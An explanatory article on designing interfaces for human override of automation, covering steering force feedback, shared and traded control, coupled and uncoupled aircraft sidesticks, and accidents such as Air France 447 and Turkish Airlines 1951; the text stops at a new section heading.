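# Force feedback and other interface design for human override of automated systems

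## What an override interface has to communicate

In an override, a person makes their own input prevail over an automated system's. A driver overrides a steering assistant by turning the wheel against it, a pilot overrides an autopilot by pushing on the control column, and an office worker overrides software by stopping it partway through a task. The interface includes everything that carries information or force between the person and the system: wheels, levers, motors, warning tones, lamps, messages and buttons. Most of the research comes from aviation and driving, where a person and a machine, or two people, can act on the same vehicle within the same second.

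Lane-keeping assistance illustrates most of the problem. It uses a camera to find the lane markings and a motor on the steering to keep the car between them. Suppose a box lies in the lane and the driver steers around it without signalling. A system that tracks only lane lines cannot distinguish this from a tired driver drifting. According to Honda's owner guide *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)*, when a car gets too close to the line with no turn signal on, the system displays a message on the dashboard, vibrates the steering wheel, and applies torque (turning force) to the steering. ManualsLib's *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)*, a page from an Acura manual, describes a version in which the torque grows as the car nears the line. So the driver feels the wheel pull back towards the box, and pull harder the further the car moves away from it.

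In a 2005 experiment, Griffiths and Gillespie gave drivers a steering wheel that guided them along the lane, then put objects in the guided path. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) report in *Haptic shared control* that drivers with guidance worked harder at the wheel and hit more of the objects than drivers who steered unaided, although the experimenters had deliberately kept the guiding forces low. The same system had improved performance by at least 30% in plain lane following, where the driver and the system were steering along the same path.

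The steering wheel in this case is an inceptor, a control that a person holds to command a vehicle. Control columns, sidesticks and thrust levers are also inceptors. The pull and the vibration are both force feedback, which means forces or movements produced at a control to inform the person holding it. Engineers also call such feedback haptic, meaning perceived by touch. A sustained force or a movement of the wheel has a direction and a size, so the driver can feel which way the assistance is steering and how hard. A vibration usually has neither and works as an alarm felt through the hands.

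The driver and the motor share authority, meaning how far each one's input determines what the system does when their inputs differ. The driver can overpower the motor, but this takes effort and perhaps time, and until then the motor alters the car's path.

### Sharing control and trading it

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, drew a distinction between shared and traded control that researchers still use. Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is an example of traded control. The driver hands over the pedals, watches, and occasionally takes them back. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus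 traded control in driving*, point out that a driver can do both at once, sharing the steering with a lane-keeping system while trading control of speed with cruise control.

De Winter and colleagues object that many writers use "shared control" for any imperfect automation that still needs a person. Under their stricter definition, a warning does not share control, because the human still has to decide and act alone. A computer that stabilises an inherently unstable military aircraft does not share control either, because no pilot could do that part of the job. In haptic shared control, the human and the automation both apply forces to one inceptor, such as a steering wheel, and each can sense the other's force. The inceptor's position remains the command to the vehicle, so a driver holding the wheel can feel the steering command that results from both inputs.

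Under traded control, an override is a discrete transfer of control, and the person needs to know that it happened. Under shared control, a driver can override the automation by degrees, for example by applying a little more force to the wheel for two seconds, without switching anything off.

### Knowing the situation and knowing the mode

One term from human-factors research for what a person has to know in order to step in is situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, set out in slides from SA Technologies, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who notices that a parked car's front wheel has turned, realises that the car may pull out, and gets ready to brake.

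The same slides cite a review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, which found that poor situation awareness was a major cause of 88% of those associated with human error. Such counts call for some caution because reviewers judge awareness afterwards, when they already know which cue the crew missed. The figure also doesn't show how many of those accidents a better display would have prevented. Experiments in automated driving have found that automation can increase situation awareness as well as reduce it.

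Mode awareness is narrower. It means knowing which functions of the automation are active and what they will do. Without it, people commit mode errors, acting in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. In Kia's *Lane Safety* settings, for example, a driver can choose steering assistance, an audible warning only, or neither. But according to ManualsLib's *Driving your vehicle*, a page from a Kia manual, the assistance switches to warning only whenever the conditions for it are not met. A driver who selected assistance earlier may therefore get a warning sound but no steering help.

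Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, describe the same burden in more complex systems. Each added mode gives the operator another option, but also another thing to understand and track. They attribute the problem to designers who add modes without supporting the extra work of tracking them.

### Five things each party may need to know

For overriding, situation and mode awareness consist of five pieces of information about the other party. This list organizes the evidence but is not an established taxonomy, and researchers divide the subject differently. For example, Abbink and colleagues propose four guidelines: the person should always remain in control, get continuous feedback about the automation's limits and functions, interact with it continuously, and benefit from better performance or lower workload.

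1. Whether the other party is acting. A driver who feels the car edge left cannot tell from that alone whether the assistance, a side wind or the slope of the road is responsible. Automation faces the matching problem and needs sensors to solve it. The system in Honda's *About Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)* does not work if the driver lets go of the wheel or fails to steer.

2. What the other party commands. This differs from what the vehicle does, because vehicles respond late and other forces act on them too. In the case of the box, the driver needs to know that the motor is steering for the lane, and the system needs some evidence that the driver means to leave it. The turn signal provides that evidence, crudely, and only when the driver remembers to use it.

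3. How firmly the other party will hold to that command. Abbink and colleagues call the automation's side of this the level of haptic authority: how forcefully the interface ties the human's input to the automation's. At one end the guiding force is absent and the driver steers manually. At the other it is too strong to overcome, and the car in effect steers itself. Two assistants can aim for exactly the same spot in the lane and differ only in this, and a driver finds out which one they have by pushing.

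4. Whose input counts now. When two people or a person and a computer command different things, the system may add the inputs together, average them or ignore one. With a single wheel the forces settle it physically and both sides feel the result. With two separate sticks a rule in software settles it, and a pilot's hand cannot feel a software rule unless someone has designed the stick to convey it.

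5. Whether an override took effect, and what remains switched on. In the Acura manual on ManualsLib, signalling suspends the lane-keeping system, which resumes once the signal is off. A driver who simply overpowers the motor has suspended nothing and should expect the pull to return at the next line.

An interface can convey some of these items without the others. A dashboard lamp may correctly show that lane keeping is on (the first item) without showing how hard the system will pull (the third). A driver can overpower the system's steering and still be wrong about what the car will do thirty seconds later.

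### Norman's argument about feedback

Interfaces often leave these questions open. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that such inadequate feedback and interaction, rather than automation itself, caused much of what people blamed on automation.

He worked from three flights. In 1985 an outer engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it could correct no further, and the aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In the second case, reported to NASA by a crew, an airliner was losing fuel from one wing and the autopilot held it level without alerting them. Both autopilots hid the fault by compensating for it so well.

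The remaining flight matters to the argument because it had no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on approach to Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied, so the silence did not alarm the first officer. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

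Norman then asked the reader to imagine a captain who hands the aircraft to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's seat, the flying is automated either way. But the first officer would probably mention that he was having to correct more and more and wondered why, whereas the autopilot makes the same corrections without alerting the crew. Norman found it understandable that designers leave out this feedback, because the automation works perfectly well without it and so the job looks finished.

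Norman's remedy was continual, unobtrusive feedback of the kind that colleagues give one another, though he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. He thought automation was capable enough to take over the work but not to handle every abnormality or keep people informed, so it should become either less intelligent or more so. He raised the same worry in a later essay on automated cars, claiming that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it learn to stop checking.

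Three incidents and a thought experiment make a plausible case for better feedback but cannot show how many accidents it would prevent. The fuel-leak case also shows that a crew can miss feedback that is in front of them. The autopilot turned the pilots' own control wheel, but the captain noticed the cocked wheel only after the flight engineer had reported an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal replay in a NASA simulator, the engineer there also missed the wheel, although he had read the incident report. A moving control is good feedback for someone whose hand is on it, but nobody needed to hold the wheel while the autopilot was flying. The crew probably had to notice the movement by eye, as they would a change on any other instrument, with everything else in the cockpit competing for their attention.

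### Sight, sound and touch

Visual signals carry the most detail. A display can name a mode or give a number and stay there until someone reads it, so it is the natural place to show what remains switched on. In Hyundai's *Lane Keeping Assist Operation*, the lane lines on the instrument cluster turn from grey to white when the system detects the markings. But a display works only if someone looks at it, and a driver swerving around a box is watching the road instead.

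Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, and it works well for announcing that something has just happened but poorly for conveying continuous information. A tone that tracked steering torque would be unbearable within minutes, and spoken words take time that a driver may not have. People miss sounds under noise or among other sounds, and they stop responding to alarms that are often wrong. Norman cited Robert Sorkin's article "Why are people turning off our alarms?" and blamed instruments that each sound a buzzer independently at a single threshold.

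Touch has the advantage of reaching the hand that has to act. Sustained force can continuously convey what the automation commands and how firmly, without the operator having to look. In Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment, guidance through the wheel cut the demand on drivers' vision by about 29%. Force feedback can also speed up responses. Abbink and colleagues report a simulator study of emergency avoidance in which drivers with force feedback responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner than drivers without it, and they take this as a sign that the muscles were responding before deliberate thought.

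The drawbacks of touch are less obvious. It fails when the hands are off the control. It is also ambiguous, since Hyundai tells owners that the wheel may feel heavier or lighter during assistance, and a wheel can feel heavy for other reasons. Force cannot convey the name of a mode. Unlike a lamp, a guiding torque also acts on the vehicle while it informs the driver. A driver who disagrees with the torque has to push against it instead of simply ignoring it, and this is how guided drivers came to hit more objects.

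For simple alerts, touch and sound also give designers more freedom in placement. In *The Spatial Resolution of Crossmodal Attention*, Gray, Mohebbi and Tan (2009) found that a tactile or auditory warning can be placed less precisely than a visual one and still speed the response to a critical event.

A popular argument for moving information off the screen rests on multiple resource theory, which predicts that two tasks interfere less when they use different senses, and also when one is spatial and the other verbal. The evidence is mixed. Castle (2007), in a thesis at Cranfield University, found that performance suffers when two touch displays of the same type run together, a reason to be wary of giving one steering wheel several vibration alerts with different meanings. When Castle paired touch tasks with visual or auditory ones, people did worse if one task was spatial and the other verbal,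 but not if both were the same kind, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. In *Multimodal cueing*, an expert panel (Baldwin, Spence and colleagues) treated the choice of channel as depending on time pressure, the complexity of the message, and how far people can rely on and trust the information. Carmakers mostly use several channels at once. For example, the Kia system described on ManualsLib's *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS) (If Equipped)* page responds to a single lane departure with a visual warning, an audible warning and a slight counter-steering torque.

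Software that acts without a physical control cannot use touch in this way. Norman listed computer operating systems alongside autopilots as systems that can leave people unsure whether their requests have been received. The same uncertainty arises with an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a sequence of its own actions, for example in a browser or a code base. Someone who types a correction while an agent is editing files needs to know whether it is still working, what it is about to change, whether it will drop its plan, and whether the correction or the original instruction governs the next step. After pressing stop, they need to know whether anything the agent started is still running. The interface has to convey all of this through a screen or a speaker, and the user may well be looking at another window.

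## How one pilot's inputs reach the other pilot

Two pilots in an airliner have to keep track of each other's inputs even when the automation is off. The pilot flying controls the flight path, while the pilot monitoring checks it and may intervene. Each has a full set of flight controls, so both can act on the aircraft at the same time, which is called dual input. How much each pilot can feel of the other's inputs depends on whether the designers linked the two sets of controls mechanically, combined the inputs only in software, or used motors to make two separate sticks move together.

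### Linked columns

In most airliners with control columns, a mechanical link joins the two pilots' columns. When the pilot flying pulls one column back, the other moves back too, and the monitoring pilot can see the movement or feel it with a hand on the column. If both pilots pull, their forces add up. If one pulls while the other pushes, the columns move in the direction of the stronger force, and each pilot feels the other's opposition. As long as the link holds, the columns share one position, so the aircraft receives one command.

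Because the two sides are linked, ice or a loose object that jams one side also jams the other. Manufacturers therefore fit a breakaway mechanism that separates the sides when the opposing forces on them exceed a threshold. If the controls jam, a pilot pushes or pulls hard until the sides separate, then flies with the one that still moves.

BEA's *Dual inputs*, a safety digest that the French air accident investigation authority published in July 2025, describes how two aircraft types behave after that. On the Boeing 777, the pitch controls separate when the two pilots' forces differ by 23 kg, and they rejoin automatically once the opposing forces fall below the threshold. While they are apart, the flight computers use the average of the two column positions. The ATR 72, a regional turboprop, needs 50 to 55 decanewtons on each column, about the weight of 51 to 56 kg, and its columns cannot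 rejoin in flight. Each then moves only the elevator on its own side of the tail. (The elevators are the hinged surfaces that pitch the nose up or down.)

The mechanism responds only to force. A colleague pulling the other way can trigger it just as a jam can.

### Airbus's unlinked sticks

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, replaced the columns with two small sidesticks, one on the outer side of each pilot. It is fly-by-wire, meaning that computers read the position of the sticks and command the actuators that move the control surfaces. The sidesticks are passive. Their feel comes only from springs and dampers, and moving one does not move the other.

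Software adds the two signals algebraically, up to the equivalent of one stick's full travel. Sampaio applied a rule of this kind in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and gives two examples in *Electronic Coupled Active Sidesticks in Dual Pilot Helicopters for Instructional Flights*. If one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes fully forward, the command is zero. If both pull halfway back, the aircraft receives the same command as from one stick pulled fully back, which is twice what the 777's averaging rule would give.

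When both pilots use their sticks, an Airbus pilot who pulls gently may get twice the expected response, or none, while the stick feels the same as usual. Airbus warns of the conflict with flashing lights and a voice that says "dual input". A pilot can also press and hold a priority button on their stick, which makes the computers ignore the other stick.

Airbus had engineering reasons for not linking the two sidesticks. Uehara and Niedermeier, in *Influence of Coupled Sidesticks on the Pilot Monitoring's Awareness During Flare*, trace them to a 1986 paper on the A320. A mechanical connection would have introduced single failures that could affect both sticks, requiring a separation mechanism. It would also have added friction, free play and inertia to a small, light control. Sidesticks also weigh less than columns, are simpler to maintain and give a clearer view of the instruments, but linked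 sidesticks could offer much of that too.

### Active sidesticks

An active sidestick contains motors that generate its feel and can reproduce the other pilot's input. Sensors measure each pilot's input, a computer calculates how the two sticks would move if a rod connected them, and the motors move both sticks accordingly. If the pilot flying pulls back, the monitoring pilot's stick also moves back. If the monitoring pilot holds it still, the pilot flying feels the resistance.

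Active sidesticks appeared first in military aircraft, notably the F-35 fighter. *A review of active inceptor systems technology* (Qi, Whidborne and Lu, 2026) identifies the Gulfstream G500 and G600 business jets, first certified in 2018, as the first civil aircraft with certified active sidesticks. Gulfstream linked the two sticks electronically, and they also move with the autopilot.

The motors have to be fast, because a late force would reflect what the colleague was doing a moment ago. SAE International, an engineering standards body, covers this in a recommended practice called ARP 5764. Qi and colleagues report these figures from it:

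| Property | Recommended figure |
|---|---|
| Closed-loop bandwidth | At least 5 Hz |
| Stability margins | At least 6 dB of gain and 45° of phase |
| Rise time | Under 75 milliseconds |
| Settling time after a step input | Under 150 milliseconds |
| Overshoot | At most 10% of the commanded force |
| Breakout force, needed to move the stick off neutral | More than 2.2 newtons |
| Maximum continuous force | Typically 133 newtons for a sidestick, up to 267 for a centre stick |

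A bandwidth of 5 Hz means, roughly, that the stick can follow commands that go back and forth five times a second. The stability margins keep the motors from oscillating if their response is stronger or later than the designers assumed. The recommended practice also requires resistance to keep increasing as the pilot moves the stick further, with no dead zones or reversals that could mislead the pilot.

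If the motors or their power fail, the stick should fall back on springs and dampers. The pilot can still fly with it, but it no longer reproduces the other pilot's input, so the crew need to know that the sticks are unlinked.

Software can also change the coupling in flight. Binet and Perret (2022), in *Development and Evaluation of Coupling Modes and Haptic Functions*, describe a European project that linked the pilots' sticks electronically and tested them in a simulator with experienced pilots. Qi and colleagues list its modes as master/slave, dual and decoupled. When the mode can change, a stick that feels free may mean either that the other pilot is doing nothing or that the sticks are no longer connected.

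### Air France 447

The best-known argument for linking sidesticks comes from Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people on board died.

BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the last four and a half minutes from the flight recorders. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, probably after ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The co-pilot in the right seat took over and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began to climb. The monitoring co-pilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying made some nose-down inputs, which slowed the climb but did not stop it.

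At 2:10:51 the stall warning began sounding continuously. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The pilot flying kept making nose-up inputs. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot called "controls to the left", took priority and moved his stick fully left twice. The pilot flying took priority back almost immediately without announcing it, and BEA could not explain why. The captain returned a few seconds later, but the aircraft remained stalled until it hit the water at 2:14:28.

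Popular accounts say the sticks played a large part in this. A writer in Smithsonian Magazine calls their behaviour a major contributor. The pilots' website Code7700 argues that with linked sticks, a pilot who recognised his colleague's contrary inputs could have worked out why the aircraft was not responding as expected.

BEA's summary of the causes, however, lists the inconsistent airspeeds first, then inappropriate control inputs, the crew's failure to connect the lost airspeeds with the right procedure, the monitoring pilot's late recognition that the flight path was wrong, and the crew's failure to recognise the stall. It does not list the unlinked sticks. For most of the fall, the two pilots were not working against each other. BEA's history of the flight mentions simultaneous inputs on the sticks about 40 seconds before the recordings end, when the aircraft had been stalled for more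 than two minutes.

The popular argument is stronger about what the monitoring pilot could have perceived. BEA acknowledges in *Dual inputs* that pilots with independent sidesticks have difficulty seeing what the other is doing. With linked sticks, the monitoring pilot on flight 447 could have felt the nose-up inputs continue after he had asked for a descent, if he had a hand on his own stick. But he would also have had to recognise that nose-up was the wrong direction. BEA found no sign that either co-pilot or the captain identified the stall, and suggests that the crew may have missed or distrusted the stall warning. Whether linked sticks would have saved the aircraft remains conjecture.

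### Simulator experiments

Experiments can isolate the effect of the link better than accidents can, though most are small. Uehara and Niedermeier summarise a 1987 simulator study by Summers and colleagues, in which the pilot flying responded fastest to the monitoring pilot's inputs when the sticks were coupled. This held both for avoiding a collision and for a go-around, in which the crew abandon a landing and climb away. The pilots preferred coupled sticks and said that the force conveyed urgency. According to Sampaio, the study compared active coupled sticks with passive uncoupled ones, so other differences in feel may have contributed to the result.

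Rees and Harris (1995) studied beginners learning to fly with controls that were either linked to the instructor's or unlinked. Their results suggested that linked controls help trainees develop their skills. The link lets a trainee feel how an expert moves the control, which is a different benefit from catching a colleague's mistake.

Uehara and Niedermeier based their first study, published in 2013, on the flight 447 accident. The monitoring pilot held a stick that reproduced the other pilot's movements during a stall in cruise, and the researchers concluded that this could improve awareness. Qi and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial, although they report that the study had four participants. A study of that size can show that pilots notice the cue and find it helpful, but not how often it would change the outcome of a stall.

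In their larger landing study, twelve pilots, all with at least 500 hours on the A320 family, monitored landings in a simulator that resembled an A320 but did not move. The researchers had only one active stick, and linking it to the passive stick on the other side caused too much delay, so they recorded a test pilot's landings and replayed them. The active stick reproduced his inputs in the coupled condition and stayed still in the uncoupled condition.

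Each participant saw five recorded landings twice, once in each condition. One landing was normal. In two, the test pilot landed hard after raising the nose too little or not at all in the flare, the nose-up movement just before touchdown. In the other two, he raised it too far. Participants rested a hand lightly on the stick and could take over below 50 feet by pressing the priority button or moving the stick.

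All 12 rated the coupling at least "useful" for perceiving the other pilot's inputs, and 11 said the same about anticipating how the aircraft would move. Eight said it made monitoring at least moderately easier. Nine considered it desirable and none undesirable.

The coupled stick did not make the pilots take over sooner. The researchers could compare 40 pairs of takeovers, each pair by the same pilot during the same recorded landing. The pilot intervened earlier with the coupled stick in 21 pairs and later in 19. Uehara and Niedermeier attribute this to training: with or without the coupled stick, the pilots followed standard procedures and waited for the aircraft to exceed an operating limit, such as 7.5° of pitch.

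Several pilots gave reasons for doubting that they should act on the stick's movement. One called it subjective, whereas the instruments "do not lie". Another worried about having too much information to manage close to the ground, and gave priority to the instruments and the outside view. A third found that the stick helped with the excessive flares but made little difference to the hard landings, which fits the way the link works. When the flying pilot fails to pull, the coupled stick stays still, so the monitoring pilot has to notice that a movement is missing.

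Others described benefits of coupling that the timing data could not show. One said that with uncoupled sticks he could not tell whether turbulence or the pilot flying was moving the aircraft. An instructor noted that pressing the priority button on an uncoupled stick can make the command jump, because the pilot taking over has to guess the position the other pilot was holding, whereas a coupled stick is already in that position.

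The experimental setting limits how far these findings generalize. The pilots knew that mistakes were coming, had no real colleague to talk to, and had never flown with coupled sidesticks before. Most of the evidence is the pilots' own ratings, and people cannot reliably report what they failed to notice. Uehara and Niedermeier recommend repeating the experiment with enough pilots for statistical analysis.

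Sampaio measured awareness more directly, with helicopter pilots acting as instructors. The simulation froze at random moments, the displays went blank, and the pilots answered questions about the situation. Four pilots gave a total of 92 answers in each condition, getting 78 right with linked sticks and 63 with unlinked ones. More than half of that gain came from questions about what the student was doing with the controls, which is the information the link transmits. The pilots got 14 of those 15 questions right with linked sticks and 6 of 15 with unlinked ones. Four pilots is a very small sample, and the statistical test treats answers from the same pilot as independent.

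### Separating the sticks on purpose

When an instructor takes over a helicopter to correct a student's mistake, feeling the student's input helps, but the instructor may not want to push against it. Sampaio reports that interference with the controls is the second most common contributing factor in loss-of-control accidents during helicopter instruction, and those helicopters have mechanically linked controls. He therefore tested letting the instructor separate electronically coupled sticks during a takeover, either by pressing a button or by pushing against the student until the force passed a threshold.

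The button worked, but pilots disagreed about it more than about any other feature, and they commented that pressing it is not the most intuitive reaction when a collision is imminent. Someone in that position pushes on the stick anyway, so a hard enough push can separate the sticks instead, but the force threshold is difficult to choose. At thresholds between 5 and 15 newtons, pilots separated the sticks by accident and were confused about whether they had done so. From 20 newtons upwards, all separations were deliberate. At 30 newtons or more, the helicopter lurched when the resistance suddenly disappeared, because the instructor was still pushing hard. The workable range was therefore 20 to 25 newtons, roughly a tenth of the force difference that separates the columns of a 777.

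The system also needed a rule for which pilot's stick would control the aircraft afterwards. Pilots rejected combining the two sticks' signals, because they often hit an obstacle or lost control that way. They preferred to give one pilot sole command.

To soften the lurch, Sampaio briefly reduced the instructor's control after the separation and then restored it over one, two or three seconds. One second worked best. With longer delays, the instructor felt that the helicopter was not responding and moved the stick too far. These timings come from a single test pilot, who flew more than 80 trials of the fading function, so they are only a starting point for a design.

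The simulator signalled a separation with a symbol on the flight display, a voice message and a vibration of the stick, because a separation changes who controls the aircraft.

### Dual input on linked controls

In *Dual inputs*, BEA describes three flights on which pilots with linked columns opposed each other hard enough to trigger the breakaway mechanism. Investigators had long regarded dual input as a problem specific to independent sidesticks.

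The first involved an Air France 777 arriving in Paris from New York. BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France* and FlightGlobal both date it to 5 April 2022, so the 5 May date in *Dual inputs* appears to be a mistake. The co-pilot was flying the approach by hand in cloud when the aircraft's bank angle surprised him. BEA puts the bank at 6° in its page on the incident and at about 0.5° in *Other reports*. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators found no fault in the flight controls. The co-pilot pulled up to go around, and the nose rose so quickly that the captain, surprised, pushed it down. For 53 seconds both pilots made inputs at once, and for 12 of those seconds they opposed each other so strongly that the pitch controls separated. The roll controls also separated twice, briefly. The crew regained control of the flight path and landed after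 a second approach.

A day earlier, an Air Tahiti ATR 72 met windshear, a sudden change in the wind, while landing on Hiva Oa in French Polynesia. The captain, who was monitoring, intervened to prevent a hard touchdown. Both pilots acted on the controls for about ten seconds, continuing after the captain called out that he was taking over. The control columns separated and could not be rejoined in flight, so the crew had to assess how the aircraft would handle before trying to land again.

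The third flight is the clearest example of a pilot failing to recognise the other's inputs through a linked column. In February 2014, a Virgin Australia Regional ATR 72 was descending towards Sydney when windshear rapidly increased its airspeed. The co-pilot reduced power and pulled the nose up to slow down. The captain, worried about exceeding the maximum speed, took hold of his own column without saying so. The co-pilot, unaware of the captain's inputs, pushed in the opposite direction. The columns separated, and the manoeuvre exceeded the aircraft's load limit, badly damaging the tail and injuring a cabin crew member.

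In all three cases the captain was monitoring and reacted instinctively to what looked like immediate danger. BEA cites a 2006 analysis in which Airbus distinguished such inputs from accidental ones, which are usually small and short, and from "comfort" inputs, which the monitoring pilot makes to adjust the flight path briefly. Instinctive inputs were larger and lasted longer. Comfort inputs are mostly harmless, but the pilot flying may try to counter an unexpected movement without realising that the other pilot caused it.

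After the Paris incident, Air France began searching the flight data of its 777s and 787s for dual inputs, including data from the previous five years. It found no other case in which the controls had separated, but it did find shorter dual inputs, typically when the monitoring pilot briefly added to the other pilot's movement at take-off or in the flare. On the 777s, these occurred 0.4 times per 1,000 flights in 2022, compared with 0.44 reported per 1,000 flights on the airline's Airbus fleet.

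Air France counted the two nearly identical rates in different ways. The 777 figure comes from an automatic search for simultaneous forces on the pitch controls lasting more than a second during manual flight. The Airbus figure counts reported occurrences, and BEA notes that the "dual input" warning encourages crews to report them. The true Airbus rate is higher if crews leave some out, but the Airbus figure is too high for a fair comparison if the warning responds to inputs that the 777 search would ignore. The figures show that dual input occurs regularly on linked controls and that pilots using them seldom report it, but they do not show whether linking affects how often it happens.

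### Why a force does not identify its source

Simple mechanics explains how the Virgin Australia co-pilot could hold a linked column without knowing that someone else was moving it. Suppose the columns are steady at some position and resist the pilots with a force *R*. The pilots' forces, *F*₁ and *F*₂, must together balance that resistance, so *F*₁ + *F*₂ = *R*. The first pilot feels only *F*₁, which equals *R* − *F*₂. To work out *F*₂, that pilot has to know *R*, which is how heavy the column would feel if nobody else were touching it.

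An experienced pilot has a good idea of how heavy the column should feel in calm air at a familiar speed. But Qi and colleagues point out that in mechanically controlled aircraft the forces rise with airspeed and with the loads of a manoeuvre. Both were changing rapidly when the Virgin Australia pilots opposed each other. A column that suddenly feels heavy could mean faster air over the tail, a jam or a colleague pulling the other way, and the right response is different in each case. The pilot should pull harder against a jam until the link breaks, but pulling harder is the worst response to a colleague's opposing input.

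Active sidesticks remove some of this ambiguity and introduce some of their own. Designers choose the stick's normal resistance, so they can make it predictable. But the motors that reproduce the other pilot's input can also stiffen the stick near a speed limit, vibrate it before a stall and move it for the autopilot. Qi and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that pilots can tell these cues apart.

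Coupling works best for a pilot who has a hand on the control and already knows that a colleague is flying. That pilot can feel the direction and size of each input before the aircraft responds, and how firmly the colleague resists a correction. A pilot who feels an unexpected force can't tell from the force alone where it comes from. On linked columns, crews depend on the pilot who takes over to say so, which BEA considers unreliable under stress. On Hiva Oa, the captain announced the takeover, but both pilots kept operating the controls.

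## How the automation's actions reach the pilot's hands

An autopilot can fly an airliner for hours, and an autothrottle can adjust its engines, without anyone touching the controls. Pilots can see and feel more of what the automation is doing if the controls move too. A back-driven control is one that the automation moves to show what it is commanding.

In older airliners, cables and pulleys joined the column to the control surfaces, so an autopilot that moved the surfaces moved the column too. *Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) describes how fly-by-wire sends the pilot's commands to the computers but returns no force or movement. Designers who want the controls to move with the autopilot have to add motors. *System for Backdrive of Flight Deck Controls During Autopilot Operation* (1998), a US patent, describes such a system for fly-by-wire aircraft that keep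 a conventional column, wheel and pedals. For sidesticks, Hegg, Smith and colleagues (1995) at Honeywell recommended motors that would link the two pilots' sticks and move them with the autopilot.

### Moving and static controls

When the autothrottle on a Boeing 737 reduces power, it pulls the thrust levers back. A pilot with a hand on them can feel the reduction before the aircraft slows, and a pilot who takes over finds the levers already set to match the engines' power. But the movement does not show which mode the autothrottle is in, its target speed or whether its sensors are accurate.

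On an Airbus A320, the thrust levers stay where the pilot put them while the automation raises and lowers the power. Their position sets the most thrust the automation may use, so it shows a limit but not the current command. The passive sidesticks also stay still under autopilot. Pilots have to learn what the automation is commanding from displays, engine sound and the aircraft's motion. According to a project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, pilots with passive controls get information from the aircraft mainly through visual cues and alarms. The project was developing active sidesticks, so its members had an interest in making this point.

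Field and Harris (1998), in *A comparative survey of the utility of cross-cockpit linkages*, surveyed 157 commercial pilots qualified on either a fly-by-wire or a conventional aircraft. The answers suggested that communication between the pilots, and between pilot and aircraft, may have degraded because the two pilots' controls were no longer linked to each other or moved by the autopilot. Field and Harris argued that this could harm situation awareness.

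The survey shows that pilots use the movement of the controls as information. It is weaker evidence about safety, because it recorded pilots' opinions, not how quickly they noticed a fault. The two groups also flew aircraft that differed in much more than their controls.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

A back-driven control can be of little help when its position looks normal, as the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 shows. The Boeing 737-800 crashed 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam Schiphol on 25 February 2009, killing nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots.

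The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one gave a height of −8 feet. The system accepted this as valid, so the autothrottle kept using it instead of switching to the right altimeter. During the approach the autothrottle entered "retard flare", a mode that normally operates only below 27 feet, and pulled the thrust levers to idle as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot, which was using the correct height from the right altimeter, kept raising the nose to hold the descent path as the speed fell.

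The crew had a cue that passive controls lack, because the levers moved to idle. Both pilots' displays also showed RETARD. But the aircraft had joined the descent path from above and needed to lose both height and speed, so idle thrust was normal at first. It became wrong only when the speed reached the selected 144 knots and the levers should have moved forward to hold it. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the crew would have had to notice an absence of change after 75 seconds, which it considered very difficult. Pilots in Uehara and Niedermeier's landing study had a similar problem when the flying pilot failed to raise the nose, because the linked stick stayed still.

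The investigators could not determine for certain why nobody noticed the falling speed in the roughly 25 seconds that remained before the stall warning. The captain was instructing the first officer and taking him through the landing checklist, while the third pilot was passing a message to the cabin crew. At 126 knots the frame around the speed figure changed colour and began to flash. When the captain called out "500 feet", the same display showed about 125 knots.

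The stall warning began at about 460 feet. Within a second someone, probably the first officer, started pushing the thrust levers forward and got them about halfway. The captain then said he was taking over, and the first officer apparently let go. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle in about a second. One of the pilots then switched off the autothrottle, but the levers stayed at idle until someone pushed them fully forward nine seconds after the warning had begun. By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet, and Boeing's tests showed that recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet of altitude.

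According to the Dutch Safety Board, the crew believed they could set the levers by hand, which would have been true in the autothrottle mode normally used in that part of the flight. The investigators could not establish whether the captain had his hand on the levers after taking over. If he did not, he could not have felt them return to idle. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), written for the Board, treats the accident as an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its operators do not expect.

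The accident limits Field and Harris's conclusion, but it doesn't support using static levers, which would have shown the crew even less. A moving control helps a pilot who is watching or touching it and has a reason to find its position odd. On flight 1951, the autothrottle's command looked reasonable for more than a minute, and the levers did not move when it stopped being reasonable.

### Cues near a limit

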